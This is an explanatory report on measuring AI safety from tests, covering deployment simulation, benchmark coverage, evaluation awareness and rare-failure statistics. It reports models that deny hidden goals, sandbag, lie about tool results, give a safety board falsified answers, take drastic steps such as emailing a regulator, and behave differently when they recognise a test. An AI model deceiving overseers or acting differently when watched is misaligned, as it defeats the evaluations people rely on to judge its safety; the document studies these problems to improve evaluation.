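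Most of FIBS is artificial, and only 5.5% of its transcripts include a model's reasoning. The probes did carry over to some lies that no reader could detect from the text. The team tested eight models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On five of them, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUC of at least 0.90. On a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the AUC was only 0.63, and the team argues that this model may not have believed it had the goal.

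These results are weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary use. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% threshold using the harmless steps of the test itself, so their recall figures apply only if a company knows the right threshold for its own agents. In BashArena, a second test with longer tasks, the team also had to ask a more specific question about hidden tasks to avoid false positives. A company would need to set the threshold using harmless steps from its own agents, with enough independent tasks to support it, and recheck it after each model update.

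## Behavioural safety tests and real use

Besides monitoring a model with probes and misuse classifiers, companies test the model itself by giving it prompts and grading what it does. They want to know how often the model will behave badly in real use (P), but their evidence is its behaviour on prompts that somebody chose (Q).

### How evaluators choose prompts

Experts write some test prompts by hand to cover a known danger. Language models generate others, often whole scenarios with invented companies and tools. Others come from attackers or from past conversations that went wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes the industry's usual mix as prompts that developers select for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

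OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real user prompts that earlier models answered badly. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on them with its behaviour in ChatGPT after release.

| Kind of bad reply | Share of replies to Challenging Prompts | Per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
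| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Selected prompts are far better for finding failures. A thousand Challenging Prompts about violence would produce about 169 bad replies for developers to study, whereas a thousand random ChatGPT replies would contain 0.14 on average.

The test prompts are a poor guide to how often failures occur in use, even though real users wrote them. The test overstates the rate of graphic violence by a factor of about 1,200 and that of sexual content by about 60, so no single factor converts test rates into rates in use. Graphic violence is more than twice as common as sexual content on the test but one-eighth as common in use. Two kinds of failure that occurred in use did not appear on the test.

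A refusal rate averaged over categories of harm can give a rare kind of request as much weight as a common one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and categories of harm. Such an average can be used to compare models on the same test, but a company that wants the refusal rate for its own users needs the rate in each category and the mix of requests it receives.

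### What a test without failures shows

Kaur points out that passing every prompt in a test limits a model's failure rate under Q but not under P. All the failures could lie in a set of cases that makes up almost none of Q and almost all of P. For example, a model might give harmful advice only after 50 messages of conversation. A test of single messages would miss this however many prompts it had, even if most users had conversations that long.

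A limit on P requires a *linking assumption*, which specifies how P relates to Q. One candidate is a cap on the importance weights. If no case is more than M times as common in real use as in the test, and the model responds to each case in the same way in both, then

R_P = Σ Q(x) · w(x) · e(x) ≤ M · R_Q

Here e(x) is the model's failure rate on case x. If a test shows that R_Q is at most 0.5%, and M is 20, the failure rate in use is at most 10%. That is a weak guarantee, and even M = 20 is optimistic for a test of a few hundred unusual prompts. If the test leaves out any kind of conversation that users have, no finite M is valid.

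Kaur also compared two popular safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One comparison used the words in each prompt and the other used a small neural network's representation of its meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another, but only about 0.06 with the real queries. By measures that compare whole distributions, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the chat data. A model that passes both has therefore not passed two independent tests of the same real traffic.

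These benchmarks differ from ordinary chat because people built them from requests that few users make. The difference matters to anyone who reads the score as a rate for typical users. It does not show that the benchmarks misrepresent real attacks, which is what their designers would care about. Kaur does not claim that it does, knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow the comparison, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

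### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tried to avoid the gap by drawing test prompts from real use, a method Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. It has five steps, in which Y is a model already in use and X is the candidate to replace it.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
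2. Have X write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading instruction for each, and count how often the grader finds it. That share is the forecast for X.
5. After releasing X, run the same audit and graders on its real traffic and compare.

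The team applied this to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with these models from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm. The other nine included lying about the results of a tool, making up facts and claiming unfinished work was done. GPT-5 graded every reply.

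The team excluded a good deal of real use from the data: users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history), employees, business accounts, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. These exclusions probably bias the sample, since people may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive. Step 5 cannot reveal the effect, because the team measured the real rates on traffic with the same exclusions. The team also used the same graders for the forecasts and the real rates, so a good forecast predicts the graders' verdicts, including their mistakes.

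### How good the forecasts were

It is easiest to forecast whether a problem will become more or less common. Nine categories also had results on Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 comparisons across the three upgrades. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did in 7 (54%).

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model scored 0%, so the test could not predict any change. When real rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 9. The simulation's advantage was therefore in spotting large changes. These matter most for release decisions, but there were only 13 of them.

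Forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to get here because the categories differ in frequency by a factor of more than 100, and common problems mostly stay common. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real ones, while GPT-5.2's old rates, with no simulation, reach 0.87.

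The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work was done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

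The team had registered a test of whether the simulation beats the assumption that every rate stays where it was. It scored each forecast p by

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of flagged replies among N in real use. A lower score means that the real count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test gave no support for a gain over assuming unchanged rates. It did very well on lying about tools, which tripled, but lost about as much on made-up facts.

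Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. This split favours the simulation, because the old rate is bound to be a poor forecast wherever rates changed. A company also cannot tell in advance which categories those will be.

The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). To turn Challenging Prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models, which made that forecast shaky. They also corrected an error in the forecast after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

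The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence a little further. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and they did not significantly beat either rival (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13). The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the later forecasts.

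The largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

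Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found it when they later ran their audit on a simulation of that release. But this was a reconstruction after the fact and covered only one fairly common behaviour.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations change after the release, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. The log-file example showed how easy it is to misread a change of setting. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes with an extra run, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real traffic. Write r(X→Y) for the rate when X answers prefixes from conversations with Y, and r(X) for X's rate in real use. Then

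r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] · [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand side is the forecast divided by the truth. The first bracket changes only the conversations, keeping the model and the simulated setting the same, while the second changes only the setting, using conversations from the same traffic. The two errors can cancel. If the change in conversations doubles the estimate and the change in setting halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

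Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. It suspects the main cause was a difference, which it has since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

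This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But it does not show that changes in prompts rarely matter. The models were released within months of one another and had broadly similar features, and the team warns against extending the result to a model with new abilities. Misbehaviour rates for the same model also varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between successive models. The team therefore suggests using the most recent conversations, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

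Tools are the hardest part of the setting to copy. An agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and websites, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the team wants to forecast. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where guessing would give 50%.

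A judge can miss a real difference, as can any two-sample test. Better evidence is that when GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions this way, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. The team used only sessions for which it had the complete code, which is another way the sample was selected.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only a model's developer has its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. People who accept those terms may avoid sensitive subjects. The conversations were also short, with two thirds of those sampled having only one or two user messages.

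Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates in 19 categories with the real rates in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rates, and the correlation between the two was 0.65. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

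The public data can separate problems that occur once in a thousand replies from those that occur once in a hundred thousand, but they are less useful for comparing models. Williams and colleagues found that using WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The estimates were much worse for six categories connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The 37 cannot be the same kind of average as the 3.6 times they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. Larger errors in the six are still plausible, because WildChat contains hardly any such conversations and reweighting cannot add them.

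Outsiders also cannot see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made the estimates for one category, concealing uncertainty, about three times worse.

In a last experiment, GPT-5.4 judged replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Ordinary chat may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking is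 much evidence of how prone a model is to rare, serious misbehaviour.

### Tests that the model can recognise

The calculations so far assume that the model responds to a given input the same way in the test and in real use. This assumption can fail if the model can recognise the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on that. It amounts to a shift caused by the test itself, because signs of a test are present in Q and mostly absent from P.

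Reweighting the prompts cannot remove this shift. Suppose an evaluator has the perfect weights for every topic, language and length. The weighted estimate is

Σ P(x) · e(x, test)

while the real rate is

Σ P(x) · e(x, real)

Here x is the request, and the second entry records whether it looks like a test. If a model responds harmfully to 0.2% of requests that look like tests and 1% of those that do not, whatever the topic, and all the test requests look like tests, then any weighting of the test results gives an estimated rate of 0.2%. Adding whether a request looks like a test to the recorded features does not help, because a request that does not look like one has probability zero in the test distribution Q, and computing its weight would require dividing by zero.

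*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of an Anthropic model's part in a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a test can overstate the danger if a model treats its surroundings as a simulation and acts more recklessly than it would with real systems. A test can also understate the danger if the model recognises that its alignment is being tested and behaves well for that reason. In more than half of their runs, most of the models in the study considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated, and they often reached opposite conclusions at different points in the same run.

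In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models whether each was a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 transcripts from tests, simulated traffic and real traffic. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

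| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.12% |

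The traditional tests often had crude giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These results are strong evidence that replayed conversations are much harder to recognise than ordinary tests. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. Before a release, the new model continues conversations that an older one began, and Li and colleagues found that judges' ratings of how test-like a transcript is depend on which model wrote it. Every judge, for example, rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which OpenAI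 can do but an outsider replaying WildChat with another company's model cannot.

### Making tests more realistic

Real conversations rarely contain the extreme situations that safety teams most want to test, so testers still have to invent them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make Petri's scenarios more convincing. At each turn, the model running the test drafts four possible moves. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the drafts go through two rounds of revision, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

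The researchers then showed pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, to the model being tested and asked it which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript half the time.

| Model under test | Test chosen as more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
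| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The tests have become more convincing but are still easy to spot. Running models inside the software of a real coding tool raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21% in coding scenarios, but left four other models at 3% or less. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* may explain part of the difficulty. It reports that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario is.

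The more realistic scenarios also drifted away from the behaviour that the evaluators had set out to test. Worrying behaviour became more common in three of the models but less common in GPT-5.5. The original scenarios had often pushed GPT-5.5 into drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, by combining documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic versions did not include that combination. A different rate on a more realistic test therefore does not prove that models had behaved differently on the old one because they recognised it as a test.

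*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent statements that it was in a test would have made the results unreliable. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo had received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic documented in February 2026.

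Anthropic had already made a similar decision about its own tests, withholding the full results of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes because Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of recognising all three (quoted in Willison, 2025). Withholding an unreliable result is better than publishing it as reassurance, but it leaves a gap in the evidence about the most serious behaviour.

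### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A test can still give a correct estimate when the model recognises it, provided the model behaves as it would in real use. In the formulas above, this means that e(x, test) equals e(x, real) for every request. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely appear to game their evaluations.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI followed the o3 model through part of its training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, the model could give a safety board a false copy of its answers to a survey about seeking power, and it did so often, at about the same rate at the start and end of the period. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming and misaligned actions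 both became more common between the end of the period and the released version.

Awareness therefore does not guarantee good behaviour. But these observations do not rule out an effect, since the model might have misbehaved even more without it. The same researchers cite experiments in which awareness changed how often o3 misbehaved.

The most direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter the model's activations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn, describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that test awareness significantly changed how open models responded to harmful requests, but the size and direction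 of the change varied between models. These interventions may change more than test recognition, because a model that is less alert to suspicious content may also be easier to fool.

Evaluators cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. Heidari and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of each of the six open models they studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of test prompts contained no sign of test awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which replies contained one. The probe may partly detect the style of benchmark questions, but Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5 describes the model's awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

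Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, dispute the usual explanation for why models change their behaviour, which is that they hide bad intentions when they detect a test. Models that were told they were talking to real users still classified 15% to 55% of the conversations as tests. Baek, Li and colleagues argue that a model that misbehaves while believing it is in a test may be giving safety researchers the striking result they seem to want, though they acknowledge that a scheming model might not always adjust its behaviour when it detects a test.

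A test would overstate the real rate of misbehaviour if the model performs for researchers, and understate it if the model hides its intentions. For common misbehaviour, a developer can find out which by comparing test results with real traffic after release. For the extreme situations in the Haiku 4.5 scenarios, there may be no real cases to compare.

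## Rare harms and tests that find no failures

A test can match real use perfectly and still be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose the test prompts are independent random draws from the deployment distribution P, the model cannot recognise the test, and the grading is perfect. Even if the model gives no harmful replies on the test, its true rate of harm may be well above zero.

### The rule of three

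If the model responds harmfully to a share p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley, a statistician, and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 cases it gives a bound of 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

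Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged across the series from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

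If AdvBench's 520 harmful requests were a random sample of real use and a model refused them all, the upper bound on its rate of harm would be 0.57%. At a million conversations a day, that bound still allows about 5,700 harmful replies daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same multiplication and states that it assumes independent events. However, the expected number requires only a constant average rate, while independence affects how much the count varies from day to day. The paper also shows how the result changes when the definition of failure expands from harmful replies alone to include other non-refusals, and then gibberish.

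The upper bound is not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from the 1983 article. A contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, and the observed rate is zero, but neither number is a sensible basis for choosing between the agents.

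Winkler and colleagues instead start from a belief about the new agent's risk and update it with the data. If a doctor expects a risk of 0.15%, like the old agent's, and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%, seeing no events in the 167 patients lowers the expected risk to 0.022%. When there are no events, though, the starting belief strongly affects the result. Several standard starting beliefs, all meant to be neutral, give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8% on the same data. An AI company could start from the previous model's rate, but its answer would then depend heavily on the new model resembling the old one.

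Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can also make a positive result look less credible than it is. In a screening programme for rare disorders, one newborn was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was about 2% when calculated with the rule of three's upper bound for the false positive rate, and about 5% with the paper's best estimate of that rate. A team that used the upper bound for a monitor with no false alarms so far would take its first alarm less seriously than it should.

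### How often a harmful model passes

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also gives the chance that a test of n prompts finds no failures in a model with a known rate of harm p. Kaur calculates this chance for common sizes of safety test. The largest of the eight test sets in that review has 2,100 prompts.

| True rate of harm | Chance of no harmful reply in 520 prompts | Chance of no harmful reply in 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to cut the chance below 5% |
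|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

A model that does harm once in 1,000 conversations would therefore pass a 520-prompt test more often than not. If the rate is ten times lower, the test needs ten times as many prompts to have the same chance of finding a failure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a product with a million daily conversations would give ten harmful replies a day.

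All these figures assume independent trials. A test with no failures is weaker evidence when its prompts are related. If the 520 prompts have an effective sample size of 274, as in the earlier design-effect example, the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the correlated outcomes where the difference matters.

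A failure rate also depends on whether evaluators count prompts or replies. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, and one of the four prompts drew a bad reply in only about half of its samples. The report did not give the total number of bad replies, so readers cannot calculate the share of replies that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

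### A clean result as evidence

Kaur also asks how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that an evaluator is deciding between two hypotheses, that a model's rate of harm is p or that it is half of p. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the evaluator's prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean result on n prompts, it is

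[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If exactly one reply is harmful, the ratio is 2 · [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 shifts them towards the lower rate. The table gives both ratios for 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after a clean result | Likelihood ratio after one harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
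| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

If an evaluator considers failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 equally likely, about 500 tests with no failures should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to 44%. For rarer harms, a result with no failures is almost no help in telling a rate from half that rate, whereas a single failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

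Suppose we use n prompts to compare a failure rate of p with a rate of p/2. A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence in opposite directions when their likelihood ratios multiply to 1. For small p, the ratios are close to e^(−np/2) and 2e^(−np/2), so this happens when np = ln 2. With 520 prompts, p is then about 1 in 750. For larger p, a clean result is the stronger evidence.

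Kaur's example of this is a rate of 1 in 100, where a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But both results favour the lower rate there, because a model that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times in 520. One failure favours the higher rate only when p is below about 1 in 375, and a clean result outweighs it there only when p is above about 1 in 750.

A team needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The team should then want a likelihood ratio of 0.01 before release. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if p is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Comparing p with a rate far below p/2 would take about half as many.

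Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a plausible limit on the size of a test. If a harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 70,000 prompts, finding no failures in a test of that size cannot halve the odds that the system can cause it. Kaur argues that for such harms developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test can get past the limit by getting more information from each prompt. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply once may get a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Even when every reply in a test is harmless, the highest of these probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

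Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The theory predicts such a line for the extreme tail of many distributions.
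4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the top 1 in 100 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in prompts. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, to 2.7 for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the top 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst prompt in a test of 1,000.

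Jones and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's Claude models, on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

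Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence of instructions, as a stand-in for harm, because finding that probability takes only a single calculation. A smaller check sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In that check, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the prompts were ordinary instructions for business or medical assistants. Its average error on the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

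The ten highest scores vary from one test set to another, and the forecasts vary with them. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Attackers who change their prompts in response to the model would break that assumption. The longest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000, and a product with billions of queries would need a much longer one.

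### Sampling where failures are common

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first did this as a baseline. They tested five open models, sampling 10,000 replies per model to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, without any jailbreak. A small language model trained for the purpose classified the replies as harmful or not.

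| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model always picks the likeliest next word | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The differences between models are more convincing than each model's own figure, because the same judge graded all the models' replies.

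Their faster method samples replies from a second model, the *proposal model*, which fails more often than the model under test. Each harmful reply x then counts with an importance weight:

weight = probability that the tested model writes x / probability that the proposal model writes x

Suppose the tested model gives one particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal model gives it half the time. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 samples from the proposal model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 1/10,000. Sampling the tested model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful replies.

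The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the tested model can. This is the full-support condition from the earlier discussion of importance weights, applied to replies instead of prompts.

For the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. On questions designed to draw out flattery or made-up facts, the method needed about a twentieth as many samples as direct sampling. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found nothing, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at the smallest probabilities. One estimate was 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm or refute. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

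For outputs rarer than 1 in 100,000, the choice of estimation method can matter a lot. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on very small language models with one to four layers. Some methods searched for triggering inputs and then reweighted them to correct for the search. These often found no such inputs, so their estimate was exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate. It scored best when the comparison penalised underestimates heavily, while a new, less biased method usually scored best when both kinds of error counted about equally. A team looking for catastrophic failures would probably prefer the overestimates.

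### Tail probabilities and the choice of prompts

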